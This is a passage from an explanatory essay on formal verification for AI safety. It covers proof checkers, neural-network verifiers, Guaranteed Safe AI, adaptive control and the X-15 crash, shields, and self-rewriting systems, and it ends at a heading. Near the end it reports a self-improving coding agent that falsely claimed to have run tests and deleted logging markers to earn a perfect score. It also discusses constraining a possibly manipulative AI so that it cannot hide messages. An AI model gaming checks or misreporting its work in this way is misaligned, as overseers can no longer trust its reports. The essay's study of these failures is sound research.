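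An AI system that often makes mistakes can therefore still produce reliable proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which its developers described in *Nature* in November 2025, is a neural network that learned to write Lean proofs by trial and error. It proved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the one that human contestants found hardest. Many of its attempts fail, but Lean rejects them.

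AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that another program had translated into Lean, sometimes wrongly. The mistakes did little harm, because proving a mistranslated statement is still useful training. People translated the Olympiad problems by hand, because those statements had to match the originals.

It can be hard to tell which statement is the right one to prove. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and in November 2025 a system called Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, proved one of them in Lean within hours. Terence Tao, another mathematician, explained that Erdős had published the problem three times and twice left out an important condition. Aristotle had proved the easier version. In January 2026, people used GPT-5.2 and Aristotle to solve another Erdős problem, but Erdős had misstated that one too, so somebody first had to work out what he meant.

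The same thing can happen with software. Lean's natural numbers don't go below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose a bank wants a proof that no withdrawal can leave an account overdrawn, and an engineer represents balances as natural numbers. The statement "the balance minus the withdrawal is never below zero" is then true even if someone withdraws a million pounds from an empty account. Lean would accept the proof, but the proof would be no evidence that the bank's safeguards work.

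Proofs are still harder to cheat on than tests. David Dalrymple makes this point in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. An AI system rewarded for passing tests may learn to write code that works only on those tests. To satisfy a proof checker, the code has to meet the specification in every case.

### Where explicit rules help, and where they run out

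People can read explicit rules, and they can combine proofs about separate parts. If one component provably keeps a car below 30 miles an hour, and another provably stops it in time from any speed below 30, then together they provably stop the car in time.

Exact rules can also cover cases unlike any in the training data. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a neural network that had learned to add. Researchers automatically converted what it had learned into Python code, then used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly. The proof covers every input, so no distribution shift can make the code wrong. In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues tried a similar method on 62 simple algorithmic tasks and recovered working code for 32 of them.

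Most practical problems have no such complete rule. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that used several hundred handwritten rules to recommend treatments for bacterial infections. In one test, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's recommendations and no more than 62.5% of any Stanford doctor's. MYCIN could also list the rules behind its advice.

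In 1984, the computer scientist John McCarthy explained that MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the diarrhoea long before then. The problem was a missing rule, so a proof that MYCIN had followed its rules would not have revealed it, even if each rule was correct.

Rules also need constant maintenance. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts a customer's computer needed. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year.

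### Letting a network search and a program check

Neurosymbolic systems combine learned and symbolic parts. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funds such work through its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme. The programme aims to build autonomous systems that can adapt and also come with evidence that they are safe.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, combines a symbolic program with a neural network. The program derives everything it can from a geometry problem. If it gets stuck, the network suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again. On 30 olympiad problems, the symbolic program solved 14 alone and 25 with the network's help. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false proof.

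This can also work for controlling machines. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for an ARIA programme she directs, Nora Ammann describes networks that search for certificates. One kind of certificate assigns a positive number to every state of a machine, and the number falls by at least a fixed amount at each step until the machine reaches its target. If such a certificate exists, the machine must reach the target, because a positive number can't keep falling by a fixed amount forever. Finding a certificate may be very hard, but checking one is much easier. The check still relies on a correct description of how the machine moves.

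### Verifying a neural network

Researchers can also prove things about a trained network directly. They specify a set of possible inputs and a condition on the output. A verifier then tries either to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set or to find an input for which it doesn't.

For example, suppose a tiny network decides how hard to steer a car back to the middle of its lane. Its input *x* is the car's distance from the middle in metres, from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The network has two hidden units, *a* and *b*, and its output *y* is the strength of the correction:

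$$a=\max(0,x),\qquad b=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=a+b$$

We want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to calculate a range for each unit in turn. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is true but too loose, because it allows for *a* and *b* both being 1, which can't happen.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If *x* is positive or zero, *b* is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *a* is 0 and *y* is again at most 1. Together, these cases prove the condition. Another remedy is to bound each unit by a straight line instead of a single number. Between −1 and 1, *a* is never more than (1 + *x*)/2 and *b* is never more than (1 − *x*)/2. The two bounds add up to 1, so *y* is at most 1.

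Splitting can settle any question like this for a network made of such units, but each unit that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, so fifty of them could mean about 10¹⁵ cases. Straight-line bounds take little compute but are often too loose in larger networks. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines both methods.

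The competition's problems vary greatly in size. Some use the ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions and have 300 hidden units each. Others use VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Verifiers can sometimes handle a network that large if the inputs can vary only a little, for instance in a few pixels, because most of the hidden units then stay either on or off and need no splitting.

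Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for these tools to verify usefully. He adds that computers round their numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not apply to the network as it runs. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, account for rounding.

Verifiers can also have bugs. In the 2025 competition, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. One entrant, NNV, also offers a method based on conformal prediction that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

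A more basic limitation is that these proofs concern only a network's inputs and outputs. In the steering example, we proved that the correction is never too strong, but not that the car stays on the road, which also depends on the tyres, the road surface and other drivers.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, propose a way to extend proofs to what happens in the world. They call it Guaranteed Safe AI, and it has three components:

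- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proved limit on the probability of harm, and also some weaker results, such as an estimate that provably approaches a correct limit as the verifier runs longer.

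The world model must describe the effects of interventions, because it has to predict what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. One form the researchers favour is a set of probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited. But the AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can show that the network's outputs are safe. So this proposal comes close to requiring provable reasoning about cause and effect, but the causal model and the proof can both be outside the system that people are asked to trust.

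A world model doesn't have to predict everything exactly for a proof to work. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 metres a second and takes one second to stop. Its world model doesn't predict where pedestrians will go, but assumes that none of them moves faster than 3 metres a second. While the robot is stopping, it travels at most 2 metres and a pedestrian at most 3. If it brakes as soon as anyone comes within 5 metres, it will have stopped before anyone can touch it. The proof depends on sensors that detect people in time. A robot this cautious will barely move on a busy pavement, and the guarantee no longer applies if somebody sprints at 8 metres a second.

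Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about the world model affects the guarantee. Suppose there is at most a probability ε that the model is wrong at each step, and a proof shows that a plan of *n* steps is safe according to the model. The probability that the plan is safe in reality is then at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is 0.1%, the guarantee for a plan of 1,000 steps is only about 37%. For the same plan to have a guarantee of 99.9%, ε would have to be about one in a million. ε can't be derived from the proof, so someone has to estimate it from evidence about the world.

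An estimate based on ordinary use may be too low, because an AI system that searches for good plans may find ones that rely on the model's mistakes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that planners can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. For example, if a nearly perfect road map includes one bridge that doesn't exist, most drivers will never notice, but a program looking for the shortest routes may send many drivers to it.

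### Can anyone model people and biology?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal guarantees won't be available soon for the threats that matter most. He gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal methods to show that it was free of certain bugs, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. In one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission will fail.

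Proving safety is harder still in biology. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested that DNA synthesis machines could come with proofs that they produce nothing dangerous. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation don't exist either. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

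*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a supporter of the approach, argues that safety doesn't require such precision. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to prove that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The post acknowledges that the defence system it describes, which would include this test, is beyond current capabilities.

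This is a good answer to the claim that we would have to simulate an entire body. But it replaces "harmless" with "unable to enter human cells", so a virus that destroyed wheat would pass. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the narrower goal of building a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That is easier to specify, but someone has to decide which pathogens to include.

By the post's own account, the approach is poorly suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. It may work where individual differences average out, as in total electricity demand.

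### Harms that are hard to specify

Some harms are hard even to define. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answers will never misinform people. A genuine photograph can mislead when somebody shows it out of context. The developer also can't know who will see an answer or what they will do with it.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that safe chatbots are not a promising use of the method. It recommends specifying which states of a system are unacceptable, without trying to define everything people value. For an electricity grid, the specification might be that the frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The post also proposes getting useful work from an AI system that might try to manipulate people by requiring it to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is possible. The system could then only give that answer or decline,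 so it could not hide a message in its choice of words.

This would work for listing a number's prime factors in order. But most useful questions, such as how to schedule a hospital's operations, have many acceptable answers. The post suggests limiting the system's freedom to choose among them, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of AI in general when they argue that it is important. He acknowledges that different advocates often make the two arguments. The criticism is fair, because success with an electricity grid would not show that the same method could make a chatbot safe. The post's best reply is that proofs could protect grids, water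 supplies and software from attacks by other AI systems, including ones that nobody can verify.

### Can the proofs get large enough?

Even a simple world model can become too large to analyse exactly. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) describes an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. The taxi's position, battery level and passenger status have 93 possible combinations on a 3 × 3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10 × 10 grid, and about ten million on a 100 × 100 grid.

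Causal reasoning can help shrink the model. Schmidt and colleagues work out which facts about the taxi's state cause it to be at risk, then merge the states that share those causes. On several standard problems, the smaller models still led to nearly optimal decisions. The method currently has to analyse the full model first, which takes a lot of computation, but causes found in a small version of a problem often apply to larger versions.

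Advocates also reply that it is enough to verify each plan or program an AI system produces, rather than the billions of numbers inside the system. The proofs can also cover short periods. One design pairs an advanced controller with a simple, cautious one. At each moment, the verifier has to prove only that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next couple of steps. If the verifier can't prove this, the cautious controller takes over.

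Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI expect AI to do much of the proof-writing and modelling. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that success rates on miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year. A system called DeepSeek-Prover-V2 then reached 89% in April 2025. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but argues that modelling and specification are harder. The miniF2F results don't rebut his argument, because the problems are already stated exactly and so don't test modelling or specification.

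The two sides also disagree about how much certainty the approach is meant to provide. Dickson says that its advocates mostly hope for failure rates of zero. In a comment on his post, Agustín Martinez Suñe, who later joined ARIA, replies that the specification can allow a stated probability of harm, and the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* supports him.

Advocates want to monitor the system while it runs, to detect when the world stops matching the model. The guarantee depends on its assumptions, so it makes sense to watch for signs that they are false, despite the objection in a comment attributed to Hatfield-Dodds that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed the guarantee. The delivery robot, for example, could measure how fast people are moving and stop if anyone exceeds 3 metres a second, although it might stop too late to protect the first person who does.

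### What became of Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest test of these ideas so far. When the programme began in 2024, ARIA planned to show that AI could run physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In late 2025 the programme's leaders cancelled plans to develop specialised AI for it, because general AI models had improved faster than they expected. Ammann writes that £18 million intended for that work went to tools for writing and checking formal models, and that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also dropped a second round of funding for physical applications. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, due to finish at the end of 2027.

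ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and it still hopes to reach areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. But even the critics expect formal methods to be useful in cybersecurity, because software follows exact rules. Hatfield-Dodds has asked for a demonstration project that might change his mind. A verified firewall would be valuable, but it wouldn't settle his main doubt about whether anyone can build a sound model of a messier part of the world.

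There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. Ammann cites an earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers on real systems, including a helicopter. One component was seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system). The work these proofs required grew quickly with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes AI will change this.

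### When is it progress to move the burden?

Hatfield-Dodds argues that Guaranteed Safe AI only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Advocates of the approach largely agree that it changes what has to be trusted. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit carefully. Like advocates of causal models, supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI add that every approach relies on assumptions and that they at least write theirs down.

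Formal proof helps if the specification and assumptions are easier to check than the system itself. The seL4 operating system kernel is a fairly good example. Its original proof ran to about 200,000 lines, but a program checks them, so nobody has to read them. People still had to check the specification, which was long, at about 4,900 lines for a kernel of 8,700. But researchers later used it to prove properties that are easier to judge, such as that one program can't alter another's data without permission. The original proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through their hardware.

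A formal proof doesn't help if the specification is as hard to judge as the system. To prove that a chatbot's advice is harmless, we would need a definition of harm and a model of everyone who might follow the advice. Checking the advice itself would probably be easier.

The hospital is somewhere in between. It can't prove that a patient will survive at home, but it could prove that its software never recommends sending an asthmatic patient home without a doctor's approval. That specification fits in one sentence, and the proof would hold even if the hospital retrained its model or the mix of patients changed. However, the rule would work only if the records correctly showed who had asthma, and a doctor would first have to know to include asthma.

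## Can adaptation itself be proved correct?

A proof about the hospital's approval rule lasts because the rule stays fixed, but it is harder to prove anything about a part that changes. Researchers have worked on this problem longest in adaptive control, where a controller adjusts its own settings while running a machine that its designers don't fully understand. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the work to the 1950s, when it began with autopilots for aircraft that flew in a wide range of conditions. An early method, the MIT rule, nudged each setting in the direction that reduced the current error. This could make the aircraft unstable, so researchers began to look for methods whose stability they could prove.

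### A controller that finds its own strength

Suppose *x* is how far a machine has strayed from where we want it, and *u* is the push that a controller applies:

$$x' = ax + u$$

Here *x′* is the rate at which *x* changes. If *a* is positive, any deviation grows by itself, like the lean of a broomstick balanced on a palm. The controller doesn't know *a*. It follows two rules:

$$u=-kx,\qquad k'=\gamma x^2$$

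The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, with strength *k*, and *k* keeps rising while there is any deviation. The number γ sets how fast *k* rises. Any fixed *k* above *a* would stabilise the machine, but nobody knows how large *a* is.

The proof that this works uses a method due to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, which is to find a quantity that can never increase. Let *k₀* be any number greater than *a*, and define

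$$V=\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{(k-k_0)^2}{2\gamma}$$

The controller doesn't need to know *k₀*, which appears only in the proof. The rate of change of *V* is

$$V'=(a-k)x^2+(k-k_0)x^2=-(k_0-a)x^2$$

Because *k₀* is greater than *a*, *V* never rises, so neither *x* nor *k* can grow without limit. *V* also can't fall below zero, so the total of *x*² over all time must be finite. Since *x* can't change arbitrarily fast, it must settle at zero. *k* never falls and can't grow without limit, so it must level off.

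The guarantee holds for every value of *a*, with no training data, but it doesn't limit how far the machine strays first. If γ is 1, *x* starts at 1 and *k* starts at 0, then for *a* = 1 the deviation peaks at about 1.4 and *k* levels off at about 2.4. For *a* = 10, the deviation reaches about 10 before it shrinks, which might be enough to destroy the machine. Engineers have many definitions of stability to distinguish such cases. In *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, Karafyllis and Krstic (2024) complain that many papers on adaptive control claim a stronger kind of stability than they prove.

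The controller also succeeds without estimating *a*. An observer who knew the starting conditions could still work out *a* from the final value of *k*, much as Richens and Everitt recover probabilities from an agent's bets.

The proof does need some causal knowledge, because it assumes that the equation has the right form and that a positive push increases *x*. If the push worked in the opposite direction, each correction would make the deviation worse, *k* would rise faster, and both would become infinite in a finite time. *Funnel control* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2023) allows the strength of the push to be unknown but still requires a known direction. The mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed in 1983 that a controller can work without this information by alternating between both directions with increasing force, though the machine may swing wildly in the meantime.

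### What the proof left out

Real machines face disturbances, such as a steady wind. A constant push from outside keeps *x* slightly away from zero, so *x*² stays positive and *k* keeps rising. Berger and colleagues give an exact example with *a* = 0, γ = 1 and a disturbance that approaches 3. After *t* seconds,

$$x=(1+t)^{-1/3},\qquad k=3\left((1+t)^{1/3}-1\right)$$

After about 1,000 seconds, *x* has fallen to 0.1 and *k* has reached 27. After a million seconds, *x* is 0.01 and *k* is 297. The deviation still shrinks to zero, but only because *k* grows without limit.

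In the ideal equation, a large *k* does no harm. But sensors and motors take time to respond, and a strong correction that arrives late can overshoot. Let *a* be 1, and add two lags of 0.1 seconds, one in the sensor and one in the motor. For a fixed *k*, the machine's motion is then governed by the solutions *s* of

$$0.01s^3+0.19s^2+0.8s+(k-1)=0$$

The motion dies away only if *k* is above 1 and 0.19 × 0.8 is greater than 0.01(*k* − 1), which means *k* must be below 16.2. Above that, the machine oscillates about 1.4 times a second, and the swings grow.

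If we add a constant disturbance of 1, with γ = 1, the deviation is roughly 1/(*k* − 1), so *k* rises more and more slowly but still reaches 16.2 after about 20 minutes. Until then the machine seems to improve, as its deviation falls to about 0.07. Once the oscillation starts, it makes *x*² larger, which raises *k* faster and makes the oscillation worse. An engineer who tested the controller for 15 minutes would have a proof and improving test results, but the machine would fail a few minutes later.

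In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that leading adaptive controllers with stability proofs could fail when their designers had left small, fast effects out of the equations. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described a slow drift into instability as a new phenomenon that doesn't occur in controllers with fixed settings. The stability proofs were correct, but real machines didn't satisfy their assumptions.

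### The X-15 accident

The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened in 1967 to one of the three X-15 rocket planes flown by NASA and the US Air Force. Its controller, the MH-96, had no such proof. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96 raised the strength of its corrections, called the gain, until it detected signs of oscillation, and then lowered it. Pilots generally rated this plane at least as highly as the other two, which had ordinary controllers, and the difference was clearest during re-entry.

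On 15 November 1967 the plane broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the accident to an experiment in a wingtip pod. The managers hadn't required anyone to test the equipment for flight conditions. A minute after launch, the experiment's motor began arcing and disturbed the plane's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, and Adams had no reliable control. One of his instruments had two display modes, and he seems to have responded to it as though it were in the other mode. Ground controllers kept telling him he was doing well. The plane turned away from its heading and went into a spin.

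The plane came out of the spin upside down and diving. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move, and 17 seconds after that the plane started to break up. Barshi and colleagues attribute its destruction to the loads from this oscillation, a known tendency of the MH-96 at high gain. They think Adams would probably have prevented it if he had switched the system off, as he was supposed to when he took manual control. They also think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble.

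The adaptive controller probably destroyed the X-15, though it didn't start the accident. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal loss of an aerospace vehicle that had adaptive flight control.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the X-15 and its MH-96 controller, and modeled the electrical fault as one control surface losing 80% of its effectiveness. The simulated plane drifted off its heading, dived and spun, and the controller's gains oscillated. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that they call "provably correct", the plane completed its flight. They conclude that such a controller would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe.

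That goes well beyond what they showed. Their design assumes that the control surfaces' limits are known, that a fault reduces the surfaces' effectiveness, and that simplified equations describe the plane well around a set of flight conditions. They chose a fault that fits these assumptions. The real accident also involved failed instruments, a misread display and poor advice from the ground, which a proof about control surfaces doesn't cover.

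### Repairs and their assumptions

After the failures of the 1980s, researchers changed the rules for adaptation so that the proofs could allow for disturbances. One such change is a dead zone, which stops *k* from rising when the deviation is small enough. Berger and colleagues prove that *k* then levels off under any bounded disturbance, and that the deviation ends up within the chosen tolerance or approaches it.

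They consider this a minor drawback because the designer can choose any tolerance. But their proof for the simple machine leaves out the lags, and a designer who knows nothing about the lags can't tell which tolerances are safe. In the example with a constant disturbance of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 lets *k* level off at about 11, which is safe. A tolerance of 0.05 would require *k* to reach 21, but the machine would start to oscillate when *k* reached 16.2.

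Another repair, called leakage or σ-modification, makes *k* decay a little all the time:

$$k'=\gamma x^2-\sigma k$$

This stops the endless growth, but it also gradually weakens the controller even when there is no disturbance. With *a* = 1, γ = 1 and σ = 0.01, the deviation settles at 0.1 instead of zero. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) shows why engineers accept this drawback. In a simulation inspired by wing rock, in which an aircraft rolls from side to side, a standard adaptive controller without leakage controlled the motion very well during a persistent disturbance. But its internal settings grew without bound, and this growth was not visible in the aircraft's motion.

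A designer can also cap *k*. In the example, a cap of 10 keeps *k* well below 16.2, but it works only if *a* is known to be less than 10. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive controller on NASA's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's. The adaptive part of the rocket's controller can change the gain of an otherwise fixed controller only within set limits.

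Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a different approach, which keeps the original rules but requires persistent excitation, meaning that the commands vary enough to reveal the machine's properties. Suppose, for example, that the strength of the push, *b*, is also unknown, so that *x′* = *ax* + *bu*. While *k* stays at 3, a machine with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 behaves exactly like one with *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, because *x′* = −2*x* in both. If *k* drops to 1.5, the first machine still settles but the second runs away. More data at *k* = 3 can't distinguish them, just as more records couldn't distinguish the two coin models. The controller has to vary its push independently of *x*, which is a small experiment.

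Experimenting on a machine also disturbs it. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described good control as a balance between probing the machine to learn about it and using caution to keep it stable. Annaswamy and Fradkov regard finding that balance as the field's grand goal.

No method of adaptation can cope with everything. In 1997 Lei Guo studied a machine that changes in steps, with random noise:

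$$x_{t+1}=\theta x_t^{\,b}+u_t+\text{noise}$$

Here θ is unknown, and *b* is a known power. Guo proved that a controller can stabilise the machine whatever the value of θ if *b* is less than 4, and that no controller can do so if *b* is 4 or more. In the second case, a small error in the estimate of θ is multiplied by such a large power of *x* that *x* can grow faster than the controller learns.

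### Shields for learning agents

These proofs rely on simple equations with a few unknown numbers. A neural network that learns by trial and error may change its behaviour in ways that no such equation describes. An engineer can instead prove something about a fixed system around the network and leave the network itself free to learn. This approach, called shielding, resembles the pairing of an advanced controller with a cautious one in Guaranteed Safe AI.

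A monitor uses a model of the system to check each action before it is taken. If the action could put the system in a state where the cautious controller, or fallback, might not be able to keep it safe, the fallback takes over.

For example, suppose a learned policy controls the flow of water into a 100-litre tank that must never overflow. The inflow can be up to 3 litres a second. The fallback closes a valve, which takes 2 seconds, so at most 6 more litres can enter. The monitor checks the level once a second and lets the policy act only when the tank holds 91 litres or less. The tank will then hold at most 94 litres at the next check, and the fallback can still stop the flow by the time it reaches 100. This holds at every check, so the tank never overflows, whatever the policy has learned.

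The proof holds however much the policy is retrained, but it can fail if the tank changes. If the valve wears out and takes 4 seconds to close, up to 12 litres enter after the fallback starts, and the level could reach 106. The shield also makes the policy less useful by preventing it from filling the top of the tank. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that methods that hand over to a traditional system at a safety threshold apply widely but limit what the AI can do.

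On the X-15, the pilot had to make the switch to fixed gains. An automatic monitor wouldn't have relied on Adams to remember, but it would have had to recognise the oscillation within seconds while the electrical system was unreliable.

Shields can be hard to compute. In 2023 Asger Horn Brorholt and colleagues built shields for systems such as a bouncing ball by simulating what happened from sample points. The results were statistically very safe, but without a full proof the researchers couldn't guarantee safety. They also found that agents that learned with the shield in place did better than agents that received it only after training, presumably because the shield blocked habits those agents had already learned.

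A shield can also adapt. In 2025 Minjae Kwon and colleagues designed one for robots whose mass or friction may change. The shield estimates these hidden properties from recent observations, predicts whether an action will bring the robot too close to an obstacle, and uses conformal prediction to allow for forecast errors. They proved a probabilistic safety guarantee and reported far fewer safety violations in simulations, including when the properties were outside the training range. This is closer to proved adaptation than a fixed shield, but the guarantee still requires forecast errors to resemble those used to calibrate the method.

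### Checking a world model while learning it

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) objects that methods such as shielding either don't scale to large problems or require an accurate model of the relevant dangers or full knowledge of how the system moves. He proposes agents that learn a world model and keep re-verifying it as they go. The agent would estimate how far its model might be wrong in each region and pass that estimate to a verifier, which would block actions it could no longer certify as safe.

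His example is a delivery robot in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, it finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the training data didn't include the forklifts that use the shortcut. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has better data.

Delgrange would build on existing methods such as safe policy improvement, in which the agent keeps every model consistent with its data and changes its policy only if the change is an improvement under all of them. Suppose the robot's usual route takes 10 minutes. The shortcut takes 8 minutes when it is clear and 20 when a forklift blocks it, so it is faster on average only if it is blocked less than a sixth of the time. After 10 clear trips, the data show with 95% confidence only that the shortcut is blocked less than 26% of the time, so the robot keeps to the old route. After 20 clear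 trips the limit is 14%, and it can switch. This guarantee assumes that the traffic stays the same, so it would no longer hold if the warehouse bought more forklifts the next day.

For places unlike any the robot has seen, Delgrange suggests that a language model could write a small program describing how the new place works, and a verifier could check plans against that program. Counterexamples and new observations would lead to a better program. But checking a plan against the program doesn't show that the program matches the warehouse. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and reports no experiment, so there is no evidence yet of how often such an agent would be wrong.

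### Systems that rewrite themselves

A more ambitious system could change any part of itself, including the part that decides on changes. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described one, which he called a Gödel machine. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. The proof search uses axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, what is known about its environment, and the reward it is meant to maximise. The machine rewrites itself only when it finds a proof that making the change now has a higher expected reward than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.

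Schmidhuber proved that each such change is optimal in a particular sense. The machine compares the change with an alternative that includes waiting for something better, so it never accepts a change when its axioms imply that waiting would be better. But if the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is beneficial. It must also ignore improvements that it can't prove, probably including most useful ones, because it is extremely hard to prove that a change to a complicated program will help in an uncertain world.

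A further problem arises when one system has to approve another that reasons the same way. Suppose system A plans to build a successor, B, that takes an action only after proving it safe, and both use the same logic, T. A can prove that any action B takes has been proved safe in T. To conclude that the action is safe, A also needs the statement "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".

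In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a consistent logic like T can prove such a statement only when it can prove directly that the action is safe. So A would have to check each of B's actions in advance, which would leave little point in building B. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. A Gödel machine would face the same obstacle in adopting a new version of itself that also acted on proofs.

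A can get around the obstacle by using a stronger logic than B, so that A can prove B's logic reliable. But then B's successor needs a weaker logic still, and a system that starts with 100 such levels can approve only 100 generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, and others after them, found partial solutions that avoid this decline, but each has drawbacks.

The obstacle limits what a system can prove about its successors, though it may matter less in practice than it seems. People who use a proof checker such as Lean already trust its logic without a proof from within that logic. They could keep the checker fixed and require every new version of a system to submit its proofs to that checker. The system could then rewrite everything except the checker, and people would rely on the same assumption as before, that the checker's logic is sound.

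### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops the requirement for proof. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, such as its tools for editing files, while its underlying language model stays fixed. The researchers test each new version on programming tasks and keep the working versions in an archive. Later versions can branch from those in the archive, so a version with a mediocre score may still lead to a good one.

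After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, and from 14% to 31% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements also helped when the agent used other language models, so they weren't specific to one model. This is good evidence that a system can improve itself considerably without proving anything. A Gödel machine that required proofs would probably have made none of these changes.

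The experiment also showed that an agent can pass a test without fixing the problem. The agent sometimes claimed to have run tests on its code when it hadn't. The researchers asked it to fix this and scored each version using log markers that recorded real tool use. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. A proof could have missed the problem in the same way if its specification had been "the log contains no sign of a false claim".

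Even with a sound test, a system that tries many changes will accept some bad ones by luck. If each useless change has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 63%. A developer can control this by making the test stricter each time, for example by allowing a 2.5% chance of error on the first change, 1.25% on the second, and so on. The total risk then never exceeds 5%, however many changes the system tries, provided that each test uses fresh data. In 2025 researchers proposed a "Statistical Gödel Machine" that limits its total risk in this way. The guarantee covers only bad changes that pass by luck, and the version that deleted the markers would have passed every test.

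## Does trust require knowing the mechanism?

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept changes to its code because they did well in tests, and nobody had to explain why they worked. Doctors accept many treatments on similar grounds. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Alex John London cites both drugs in arguing for relying on verified accuracy.

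### London's argument

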